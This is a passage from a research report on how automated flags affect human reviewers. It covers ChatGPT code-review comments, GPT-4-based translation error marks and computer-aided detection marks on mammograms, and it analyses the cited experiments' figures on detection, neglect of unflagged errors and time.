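The comparison with 50% may also be unfair, because ChatGPT probably named the easier issues. If an unaided reviewer finds 80% of the issues that ChatGPT names, she finds only 28% of the others, which is not much above the estimates for reviewers with flags. If the unaided reviewer finds all the issues that ChatGPT names, she finds only 14% of the others, and the flags may have caused no neglect.

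Tufano and colleagues see other signs that flags narrowed the search. Reviewers without flags commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those given ChatGPT's reviews. For the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's comments raised only three. But everyone who reviewed a given program with ChatGPT's help received the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews would overlap more even if each of them searched as widely as an unaided reviewer.

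The complete reviews allow a cleaner check, because they listed only planted issues. On average, reviewers given these kept all 4.0 planted issues and added 5.6 of their own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues on average, of which about two were planted, so they found about as many other issues (5.7). This calculation is rough too, and a count doesn't show whether the additional issues were equally serious. Still, it is evidence against a strong form of neglect, in which reviewers stop looking once they have a list.

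ChatGPT's reviews may have had a worse effect because they contained more than twice as many issues. The programs had four planted issues on average, and only about 1.7 of the 8.8 issues in a ChatGPT review were planted. The reviewer also had to read the other seven or so, and she might have felt that she had a full review before looking for anything herself.

### Why even complete flags saved no time

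Reviews took longer on average with flags than without, though none of the differences were statistically significant. Even reviewers who received a list of every planted issue didn't finish sooner.

Tufano and colleagues explain that reviewers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. Those given complete reviews spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. This five-minute difference accounts for only a third of the 15-minute difference in total time. If the rest of the difference is real, the reviewers given complete reviews spent that extra time reading the code or running the program.

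Reviewers also couldn't know whether the list was complete. The 5.6 issues they added suggest that they reviewed the whole program as usual and also checked the comments. In the worked example from the theory section, flags save time only because the reviewer skips or skims the other spans. These developers apparently did neither, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have taken if they had been told to read only the flagged lines.

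The reviewers weren't much more confident with flags either. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 3.5 without flags, 3.7 with ChatGPT's review and 3.8 with the complete review, and these differences could be due to chance. Tufano and colleagues suggest that comments point to faults without helping the reviewer understand the program, which would give the reviewer good reason to keep reading.

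### How far the results reach

The experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect real effects. They excluded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, which left about 20 per condition. A few long reviews also raised the means. Reviews with ChatGPT's help took 14 minutes longer on average than reviews without flags, but the median was only 5 minutes longer. The results don't prove that flags slow reviewers down, but they provide no evidence that flags make reviews faster.

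The result for planted issues is similarly uncertain. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT's reviews had almost no effect on the odds of finding an issue, but the 95% interval runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. If unaided reviewers find an issue half the time, reviewers with ChatGPT's reviews could find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. The interval should probably be wider, because the model doesn't account for some reviewers being better than others at finding issues in general.

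The reviewers also had more time for each line than many engineers do. The programs averaged 250 lines, and an unaided review took 42 minutes. At that pace, the 1,200 lines of refund code from the first section would take more than three hours to review, and the engineer has one. Tufano and colleagues mention no time limit, though some participants may have been in a hurry for their own reasons. The results may therefore not hold for reviewers who are short of time, and those are the reviewers flags helped most in the worked example.

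Some of the planted issues were cross-span errors, such as duplicated code and comments that contradict the code. But Tufano and colleagues don't report separately how often reviewers found these, and the programs were so short that no two parts were very far apart.

The model is also out of date. For reviewers who find half of the issues unaided, the break-even recall from the theory section is at least 50%, and ChatGPT's was only 42%. A current model with a more careful prompt might pass that threshold, and the complete reviews show that developers will accept correct comments.

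The result for time depends less on the model, because people wrote the content of the complete reviews. It may depend more on participants' experience with automated reviewers. Tufano and colleagues note that some participants may never have used one and so couldn't judge how far to trust it. After a year of daily use, a developer might check comments faster or stop checking them.

Tufano and colleagues call for replications. These would be most informative if they recorded, for each planted issue, whether the flags had named it.

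### Showing the flags last

Tufano and colleagues recommend using the automated review as a second opinion, after reviewers have written their own comments. Radiologists have also tried this order with marked images.

How much it would help depends on how far the reviewer and the flagger find the same issues. Suppose that she finds 50% of them unaided and then accepts every correct comment from a ChatGPT review that names 42%. If all of ChatGPT's issues are among those she has already found, she stays at 50%. If her chance of finding an issue doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT names it, she reaches

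1 − 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.71, or 71%.

The highest possible figure is 92%, if they have no issues in common. Reviewers who saw the same comments first reached only 50%, so showing the flags last looks better unless the overlap is nearly complete. But Tufano and colleagues didn't test that order, and a reviewer who has just finished her own review may be tired or less willing to accept additions.

This order can't save time, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge, but the flags hadn't saved their participants time anyway.

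### Whether a flag distracts from other errors

A flag might also help a reviewer find errors elsewhere, by reminding her of a kind of error she wasn't looking for. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with comments from an earlier human reviewer. Each of 85 participants, most of them programmers, reviewed one of two Java code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. About half the participants saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers counted how many participants found the other matching bug and how many found the third bug.

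One type was a missing null check, which lets a program crash when a value is absent. The other was a corner case, an unusual input that the code handles wrongly.

| Bug in the comment | Bug to find | Found with comment | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Another missing null check | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Missing null check | Corner case | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
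| Corner case | Missing null check | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment made a large difference only when the error was a missing check on a value that a function receives from elsewhere in the program. Reviewers rarely look for this kind of error because they tend to assume that the other code has already checked the value, and the comment reminded them to look. For errors like this, a flag can raise the detection rate in unflagged text (the d_u of the theory section) above what it would be without flags. In the refund program, a comment about one amount in the wrong currency unit might make the engineer check the units of all the others.

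Spadini and colleagues found no significant loss on the bugs of the other type and concluded that comments act as reminders rather than distractions. But in both code changes, participants who saw a comment found the other type slightly less often. Overall, 27 of 43 participants (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without. With groups this small, the real effect could be anything from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. The comment group also saw only a single correct comment, which gives reviewers much less reason to relax than a review that looks finished.

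Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights without comments. Thirty programmers each tried to correct three short programs written by Codex, a 2022 model, and had up to ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens that earlier programmers had changed most often.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Often-edited tokens |
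|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program (mean) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on often-edited tokens than with highlights on low-probability ones. They were also faster than programmers without highlights, but that difference was just short of statistically significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The experiment tested the best possible case for edit-based highlights, because the highlights were based on edits by people who had already corrected the same code.

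Highlighting helped only when it marked something worth changing. Programmers changed 65% of the often-edited tokens when they were highlighted and 47% of them when they weren't. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. One participant reported ignoring the low-probability highlights completely because there were so many.

The overall edit rates give no sign that the edit-based highlights made programmers neglect unhighlighted tokens. Programmers changed 13% of the unhighlighted tokens, compared with 21% of all tokens when there were no highlights, but the 21% includes the often-edited tokens, which are the most likely to be wrong. Removing those tokens lowers the 21% to about 13%, according to a rough calculation from the overall rates.

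In interviews, though, several participants said they had assumed that code without a highlight was correct. One said: "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." One program lacked code for a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights handed in the program without fixing this omission, as did two of the eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking likely omissions in the margin, next to where the missing code should go.

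### Reading order and labels

Flags can also change what a reviewer finds by changing her reading order. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants to review a change to five files of about 50 lines each. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

One bug was a corner case. Participants found it 61% of the time (34 of 56) when its file came first and 36% of the time (18 of 50) when it came last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds, which means the chance of finding the bug was about 41% lower. The other bug was a missing command that let the program continue into the wrong branch. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

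Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them believed that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

In flagged-span review, the unflagged spans come last, so the reviewer may find fewer errors there because of their position alone, even if she doesn't trust the flags. But reviewers of whole outputs neglect some parts too, and in most tools alphabetical order determines which ones. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first, which would at least be a better basis for the order.

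Real projects show a similar pattern. In pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 138 popular Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files further down the list of files received fewer comments. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that the number of comments doesn't measure how effective a review was, and instead examines whether a file's position is linked to later bug fixes.

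Memory seems to matter most for cross-span errors. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory capacity were better at finding defects spread over several places. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other defects. Software can reduce some of the need to remember. Tufano and colleagues describe a small experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 people reviewed code with and without a tool that analyses which other parts of a program a change affects. With the tool, they worked quickly and found more bugs.

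A label can attract attention even if it doesn't warn of an error. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

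Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. For a complex function of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, while for very short passages it made little difference. Yet 20 of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code the same way. Participants' eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that participants read labelled code no more thoroughly.

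Khojah and colleagues attribute the extra time to participants' belief that an AI had written the code. However, the label also came with a coloured highlight and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and either could have held their attention. They didn't measure how many faults participants found, so the extra time may not have improved the reviews. They also compared each labelled passage only with the same passage unlabelled, so it's unclear whether the rest of the file received less attention.

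Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews, and seven of these treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth to check the code against it. This can reveal omissions. If the engineer could see the shop's original request next to the refund code, she could look for the line that requires a manager to approve refunds above 500 euros and see that it is missing.

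## Experiments with professional translators

Machine translation is a convenient field for testing flags. People who evaluate translations already record errors as marked spans, so flaggers and reviewers produce the same kind of output. Many of the reviewers are professionals, and they can check each sentence against the source text. Experts also mark errors in the output of competing systems for the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and later studies reused the 2023 translations with several other groups of reviewers.

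Translators review machine output as *annotators* or *post-editors*. Annotators mark the errors and grade the translation, usually to help developers compare systems. Post-editors correct the translation so that someone can use it.

### Annotators who start from a draft

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested pre-filled review in annotation. They hired 21 professional translators to assess 13 German versions of the same English texts, 12 by machines and one by a human. The segments averaged 18 words. The translators had to mark every error in a segment as minor or major and then score the segment from 0 to 100. They marked omissions on a "[missing]" tag.

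The flagger was GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 to list a translation's errors. Zouhar and colleagues wanted a flagger with high recall, even if it produced false flags, because deleting a false flag takes an annotator less time than searching for a missed error. Annotators started with GEMBA's flags and could delete, move or regrade them and add their own.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
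| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score given | 81.8 | 76.7 |

### Time per segment and time per error

Annotators with flags spent 10% less time on each segment but 56% less on each marked error. Time per error fell so much mainly because they marked many more errors. If they had marked as many as annotators without flags, saving six seconds per segment would have reduced the time per error only from 71 seconds to about 64. GEMBA flagged 1.51 errors per segment, so even someone who approved all of a segment's flags in five seconds without reading it would take only about three seconds per error.

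The 71 seconds also don't match the paper's averages. Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 errors gives 129 seconds per error, and dividing 52 by 1.63 gives 32, close to the reported 31. Zouhar and colleagues don't explain how they calculated either figure. They may have left out segments in which the annotator marked nothing. Annotators without flags probably had many such segments and those with flags had few, so leaving them out would lower the first figure a lot and barely change the second.

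The engineer with one hour to review the refund code needs to know the time per output to tell whether she will finish. Time per error also matters because it indicates how many errors she will find in that hour, but only if the marks are correct.

Even the six seconds may not be due to the flags. The figures for annotators without flags match those that *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports for eight bilingual annotators in an earlier experiment. Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared different people working in different campaigns. Breaks also make such timings unreliable. Kocmi and colleagues report a median of 29 seconds per segment without flags, half the 58 seconds in the comparison.

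The editing software can make a difference of similar size. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual speakers marked errors in two annotation tools. They averaged 145 seconds per item in one and 124 in the other, a 14% difference that could be due to chance.

### How many errors there were to find

Kocmi and colleagues show how much the number of errors depends on who is counting. All these groups marked the same translations, without flags:

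| Annotators | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|
| Eight bilingual annotators | 0.45 |
| Ten professionals who also classified each error by type | 0.53 |
| Ten translators from another agency | 1.00 |
| WMT's experts | 3.37 |

GEMBA flagged 1.51 spans per segment, more than three times as many as the first group marked but less than half of the 3.37 that WMT's experts marked. Measured against the experts' annotations, its recall is at most 45% (1.51/3.37), even if every flag is correct. So a flagger's recall can depend heavily on which group's annotations are used as the standard.

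It is also unclear how many of the extra marks were real errors. The scores of annotators who saw flags agreed somewhat better with the WMT experts' judgements, which suggests that some were real. These annotators also agreed more with one another, with the correlation between two annotators' scores rising from 0.38 to 0.53. But people who start from the same flags would probably agree more even if the flags were wrong.

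GEMBA may also have been biased towards its own model's writing. It ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first, and so did the annotators who worked from its flags. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using different models to translate and to flag. The same advice would apply to the refund code if one model both wrote and checked it.

Newer models still don't reliably mark the same spans as professionals. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* measures agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when two sets of marks match perfectly. When any overlap counted as a match, professionals who annotated the 2023 texts scored 0.51 against one another, and four models run without much reasoning scored 0.39 to 0.44 against the professionals. The gap was much wider in WMT's 2025 competition, which counted matching characters. The best systems scored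 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.47 for humans.

### Planted nonsense without a flag

Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether flags made annotators neglect the rest of the text. They replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, so that "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The random words never had a flag, though other words in the sentence might. Each annotator saw both the altered version and the original, in random order.

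| How the annotator reacted | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the nonsense | 56% | 71% |
| Marked more errors in the damaged version than in the original | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

The marks suggest that annotators with flags read unflagged text more carefully, while the scores suggest the opposite. Annotators without flags lowered the score far more often than they marked the nonsense, so many must have noticed it and not bothered to mark it. Annotators with flags may therefore have marked it more often because they were more willing to mark errors, not because they read more closely. The scores are also hard to interpret, because annotators with flags gave the original versions lower scores on average (75.8 compared with 79.5), probably because the flags drew attention to other faults. This left less room for the score to fall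 when the translation was damaged.

The test rules out the worst kind of neglect, in which annotators stop reading unflagged text. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because a squirrel in a sentence about a meeting is much easier to notice than 50 mg where the source has 5 mg.

Annotators also trusted the flags less after seeing the flagger miss something obvious. They accepted 84% of flags in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after. This was not necessarily an improvement, because a missed error is evidence of low recall but little evidence of whether the flags that do appear are correct. Annotators may have started checking flags properly, or they may have rejected good ones. They showed no sign of growing complacent, since they edited the flags as much at the end of the task as at the beginning.

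### Skipping segments without flags

The largest saving in the study comes from leaving some segments unread. GEMBA found no errors in 24% of segments, and in 88% of those the annotators added none either. Zouhar and colleagues calculated that if annotators had skipped these segments and each had automatically been scored 100, only one of the 78 possible comparisons between two translations would have come out differently. They estimate that a similar filter could save almost a quarter of the annotation budget. The time saved would probably be a little less, because segments with no flags tend to be slightly quicker to annotate.

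The 88% doesn't prove that these segments were free of errors. The annotators could see that GEMBA had flagged nothing, and if that made them check less carefully, they would have marked fewer errors than there were. A blind random check, like the one in the theory section, would give a better estimate.

Missed errors matter less when comparing systems, since they may affect every system about equally. Annotators found errors in 12% of the unflagged segments, or about 3% of all segments. A post-editor who skipped the unflagged segments would send those errors to the client.

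This kind of filtering may work less well on longer passages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found that professionals barely agreed on which segments were free of errors, with an F1 of 0.10. It attributes this to segments several paragraphs long, in which one annotator or another nearly always finds a small fault.

### Annotators who find more than the flagger

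Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested flags at Google with 18 professional translators who regularly annotate translations. Without flags, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two flaggers in the study, GEMBA and a specially trained version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They then revised existing sets of marks without being told whether these came from a flagger, a colleague or themselves. For translations from English into German, they made these changes per 100 existing marks:

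| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 10 | 6 | 83 | 41 |
| A colleague | 21 | 12 | 67 | 55 |
| A flagger | 25 | 28 | 48 | 202 |

The results for Chinese into English were similar, with 174 new errors per 100 flags.

These figures allow a rough check of whether flags led annotators to neglect unflagged errors. For every 100 flags, annotators of the German texts accepted 75, some with changes, deleted 25, and added 202 marks of their own. They ended with 277 marks, compared with about 270 when they worked without flags. If they would have marked all 75 accepted errors without flags, they would also have found about 195 others, so adding 202 shows no neglect. If they would have marked only half of the 75, they would have found about 232 others, and 202 is 13% fewer. For the Chinese texts, the same calculation gives a shortfall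 of 13% in the first case and 26% in the second.

But the annotators had already marked the same translations once without flags, so they may have remembered some of the errors. They also found new errors when they revised their own marks, which shows that a second reading alone can add some. The figures for added errors are therefore probably higher than they would be for first-time readers.

Even with this head start, the flags saved the annotators only 12% of their time on the Chinese texts and 2% on the German ones. The flaggers caught at most 100 of the 270 errors (37%), so the annotators still had to find most errors themselves.

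The flags seemed to improve the annotations slightly. Riley and colleagues had no answer key, so their standard was a set of human annotations that a person had revised. With flags, annotators agreed more often with this standard about which of two translations was better. Agreement rose by 0.2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the language pair and on who had done the revising.

Riley and colleagues tested whether annotators would accept false flags by marking random words as major errors in one document per language pair. They chose words that none of the three earlier annotators had marked. On average, annotators kept 13% of these false flags unchanged in the Chinese texts and 25% in the German ones. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, but one annotator kept 79%. A team that uses pre-filled reviews could plant a few false flags to find reviewers like this one.

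### Post-editors who correct the text

Sarti and colleagues studied post-editing, where reviewers have to write corrections themselves even when errors are flagged. In the main experiment, 24 professionals edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, with segments of about 21 words. Another 18 helped prepare the highlights or assess the results, for a total of 42.

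Each language had 12 editors, three in each of four conditions:

- **No highlights.**
- **xCOMET highlights**, from the detector trained on human-marked errors.
- **Uncertainty highlights**, based on how much the translation model's word probabilities varied between runs.
- **Human-based highlights**, which marked passages that at least two of three other translators had changed.

All the editors first worked on a few documents under the same conditions. Sarti and colleagues used their speeds to put one fast, one average and one slow editor in each group.

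#### Speed

No kind of highlight, including the human-based ones, made editors systematically faster. Speed depended more on the editor than on the highlights, and it also varied with the type of text. Compared with their own speed on similar documents without highlights, two thirds of the editors were up to twice as slow on medical texts, and the same proportion were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlight in a medical abstract often leads to a slow check of terminology, whereas a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix.

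The paper also says that highlights made the Italian editors faster, but in its statistical model of editing time, the terms for the effect of highlights in Italian are all positive, which points towards slower editing.

#### Changes outside the highlights

Sarti and colleagues also compared how much editors changed inside and outside the highlights. Their figures make it possible to work out how much of the unhighlighted text editors changed, and how much of the same passages editors without highlights changed:

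| Language and highlights | Editors with highlights | Editors without highlights, same passages |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, human-based | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, xCOMET | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, human-based | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, xCOMET | 7% | 12% |

With highlights, the Italian editors changed much more of the unhighlighted text, as if the highlights had made them stricter everywhere. The Dutch editors changed a third to a half less of it, which looks like neglect. Sarti and colleagues think cultural factors may explain the difference.

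A simpler explanation for the Dutch result is that one editor distorted the comparison. Of the three Dutch editors who worked without highlights, one changed 32% of the text in the social media posts, while the other two changed 7% and 18%. In the medical texts, she changed 19% and the others changed 2% and 10%. If she is excluded, the apparent neglect largely disappears. The Italian result also rests on only three editors per condition, though for Italian all three kinds of highlight increased editing in both kinds of text.

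#### Planted errors and final quality

The benefit is clearer for the 13 planted errors. In one, the Italian translation of a medical abstract had "protein kinase" in place of "alkaline phosphatase", a different enzyme.

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Human-based | 65% | 63% |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| xCOMET | 62% | 60% |

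The uncertainty highlights marked all of these errors, but editors corrected only 60% of them. In the theory section's terms, r was 1 and d_f was 0.6. The highlights came without an explanation, and an editor who isn't a biochemist may see nothing wrong with a protein kinase. Editors corrected just as many planted errors with xCOMET, although it highlighted far fewer of them. The highlights may have made editors more alert in general, but there were only six editors per condition, so differences between individuals could also explain the result.

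xCOMET missed three of the planted errors in both languages. Editors with its highlights corrected them 36% of the time, compared with 39% for editors without highlights. The averages conceal large differences in both directions. All six editors without highlights removed an added passage that only half of the xCOMET group removed. None of them corrected a wrong acronym that some of the xCOMET group did correct. Three errors can't settle whether there was neglect.

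Highlights made no consistent difference to the errors that the translation model had made itself. Other professionals counted the major errors in a sample of 148 segments before and after editing:

| Version | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with human-based highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |
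| Edited with xCOMET highlights | 28 | 30 |

Editors with human-based highlights left the fewest errors in Italian but the most in Dutch. Editors with uncertainty highlights showed the opposite pattern. In both languages, editors with xCOMET highlights left more major errors than editors without highlights. With three editors per group, these differences may mostly reflect who was in each group, but they give no reason to expect highlights to improve editing in general. Judged only by the planted errors, highlights would have seemed to help.

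Most editors said the highlights hadn't influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some said that after noticing unhighlighted errors, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. Results on the planted errors suggest that the highlights helped more than editors realised, so users' impressions of such tools are weak evidence of what the tools do. *TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that an editing tool with predicted errors made annotation easier, but the same caution applies because the finding is based on users' ratings of their own workload.

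### Why the results differ from those for code

Translators who were shown flags lost little or no time overall, and post-editors corrected more planted errors. Developers who started from ChatGPT's comments saved no time and did not find more of the planted issues.

Segment length probably explains part of the difference. A translator can read an 18-word sentence and its source in a few seconds, and everything she needs to judge a flag is usually on the screen. A developer may have to follow a value through several functions before she knows whether a comment is right. Checking a flag on code therefore takes longer, and a false one wastes more time.

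Short segments also limit how much time flags can save. Annotators and post-editors are responsible for every sentence, so they read the unflagged ones too, and flags can shorten only the search for errors within each sentence. Skipping unflagged segments entirely offered a larger saving because it was the only method that reduced the amount of reading.

An annotator produces a list of marked errors, so once she agrees with a flag, she has finished that part of her work. This is why flags could more than triple the number of marks while slightly reducing the time annotators took. A post-editor who agrees with a flag still has to find the right wording. A code reviewer still has to decide whether the problem is worth the programmer's time, whereas a translation annotator can mark a slightly awkward word with almost no effort.

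Translation studies also provide little evidence about cross-span errors, such as the contract with two words for "tenant". Annotators have a category for inconsistency, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found that professionals almost never marked the same cases, with an F1 of 0.08. Models scored no higher, at 0.01 to 0.05. This lack of agreement would make it hard to measure whether flags help anyone find these errors. Researchers could avoid the problem by planting inconsistencies several paragraphs apart, but the planted errors in these experiments were mostly wrong words, names, numbers and negations that a reviewer could detect by comparing one sentence with its source.

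## Experiments with marked medical images

Radiologists have worked with flags for more than twenty years. In *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software marks places on a scan that may contain a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue), and a human reader inspects each one and decides what it is.

Scans are well suited to measuring how much reviewers neglect unflagged parts. In the code-review experiment, the unflagged issues may have been harder to find. With scans, researchers can copy a cancer onto a healthy image and choose whether to mark it, so that marked and unmarked cancers are equally hard to see. They can also show a radiologist the same scan again weeks later, without the marks.

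### Stopping the search early

The clearest measurement comes from *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), which used letters instead of scans. Its 163 participants, nearly all recruited online, each searched 300 images of 12 grey letters partly hidden by a texture that imitates breast tissue. A third of the images contained one T among the Ls. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every image with a T and in half of the images without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for the group with reliable circles and 25% of the time for the group with unreliable circles.

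| | No circles | Reliable circles | Unreliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| T found when circled | – | 89% | 84% |
| T found when another letter was circled | – | 42% | 62% |
| T found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Seconds before answering "no T", with a circle on an L | – | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Seconds before answering "no T", without a circle | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

The reliable circles marked 75% of the Ts (r). People found 89% of the circled Ts (d_f) and 42% of the uncircled ones (d_u), compared with 63% of Ts when there were no circles (d_0). The circles therefore reduced detection of uncircled Ts by a third. People still found more Ts overall, and if d_f and d_u had stayed the same, the circles would have helped at any recall above about 45%.

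When there was no T, people with reliable circles also stopped searching about a quarter earlier than people without circles, and slightly earlier still when an L was circled. This *early stopping of search* was partly sensible. Once they saw that the circled letter was an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was only 20%, as calculated from the experiment's design. With unreliable circles the chance was 43%, and that group searched as long as people without circles.

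Moher and colleagues didn't tell participants how reliable the circles were, but participants could learn this from 50 practice images because they found out immediately whether each answer was right. An engineer may not learn for months that a flagger missed a bug, so she could easily keep trusting an unreliable one.

### Marks during or after the first reading

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes this result and tests how marks work when cancers are fairly rare.

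Twenty people without medical training, recruited through a university, took part in each of two experiments. After some practice, they viewed 1,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) under each condition and said whether each one contained a cancer. Of the 100 that did, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box elsewhere in the image, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

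In the first experiment, the boxes either appeared with the image or stayed hidden until the participant had answered and asked to see them. In the second, participants answered first, then always saw any boxes and could change their answer.

| Experiment and timing | Cancers missed | Healthy images judged to have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| First: boxes from the start | 26% | 30% |
| First: boxes on request | 32% | 17% |
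| Second: boxes from the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second: boxes after the first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Participants asked for the boxes in only 34% of cases, and no more often for images with a cancer than for healthy ones. Kunar notes that readers in an earlier study by Hupse and colleagues also made little use of optional marks. A button that reveals flags may therefore do little to help reviewers find errors, because a reviewer who has overlooked an error has no particular reason to press it.

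Showing the boxes after participants' first answer, rather than from the start, reduced misses overall, but the effect depended on where the box was. When the box surrounded the cancer, participants missed more cancers with later boxes (11%) than with boxes from the start (6%), perhaps because they held on to their first answer. When the box was elsewhere, they missed fewer with later boxes. When the software drew no box, reading the image unaided first made no significant difference.

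The gain on images with a misplaced box is also hard to interpret. Participants took an average of 1.25 seconds over the first answer and 0.52 seconds over the second, which left little time to search the image again. Some may have changed their answer to "cancer" because of the misplaced box, and this counted as finding the cancer. If so, false alarms should also have risen on healthy images with a box, but they didn't rise significantly. Kunar suggests asking participants in future experiments to click on the cancer, which would show whether they had found it.

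When Kunar published these results, the US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to read the image before seeing CAD marks. But radiologists who expect marks may read less carefully the first time. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on the first reading when they expected marks than when they read without CAD. She thinks her own results count against this worry. But she compared marks shown at two different times and had no condition without marks, so her participants could have read less carefully in both conditions.

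Marks shown after a first reading can only help if the reader accepts them. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation* reports that doctors reading chest X-rays accepted the software's mark for 78 of 117 lesions they had first missed (67%). Experts and non-experts accepted about the same share. The software helped least with obscure lesions, because it found only half of them, compared with 93% of distinct lesions, and readers accepted its marks on them less often.

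### Messages and warnings

Software can also give its advice in words. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments with 36 to 39 laypeople each. Participants judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. They saw a message that cancer was suspected beside 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 without. The remaining images had no message in two experiments and a message that cancer was absent or unlikely in the other two.

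The difference in misses between cancers with and without a warning was larger when every image had a message, so an explicit all-clear may discourage searching more than the absence of a warning does. This would be a reason not to put a green tick beside unflagged functions in code.

Patterson and Kunar also compared "Cancer Present" with "Cancer Likely". "Cancer Present" produced a larger difference between images with and without a warning, but people missed the fewest cancers overall when the software used that wording and showed no message on the other images. Relying less on the advice therefore didn't mean detecting more cancers. In the experiment that used "Cancer Likely" and no all-clear, people missed more cancers with the warning than without it, which Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain. None of the experiments had a condition without advice, so they don't show how many cancers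 the messages caused people to miss.

Warnings about the software itself may need to be blunt. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that telling people about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced their over-reliance on it.

### What happens when radiologists see marks

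Professionals show a similar loss on unmarked cancers. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten mammography readers to read a set of cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool did not mark. The median reader found 71% of these alone but only 39% with the tool. The readers' median experience was 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team.

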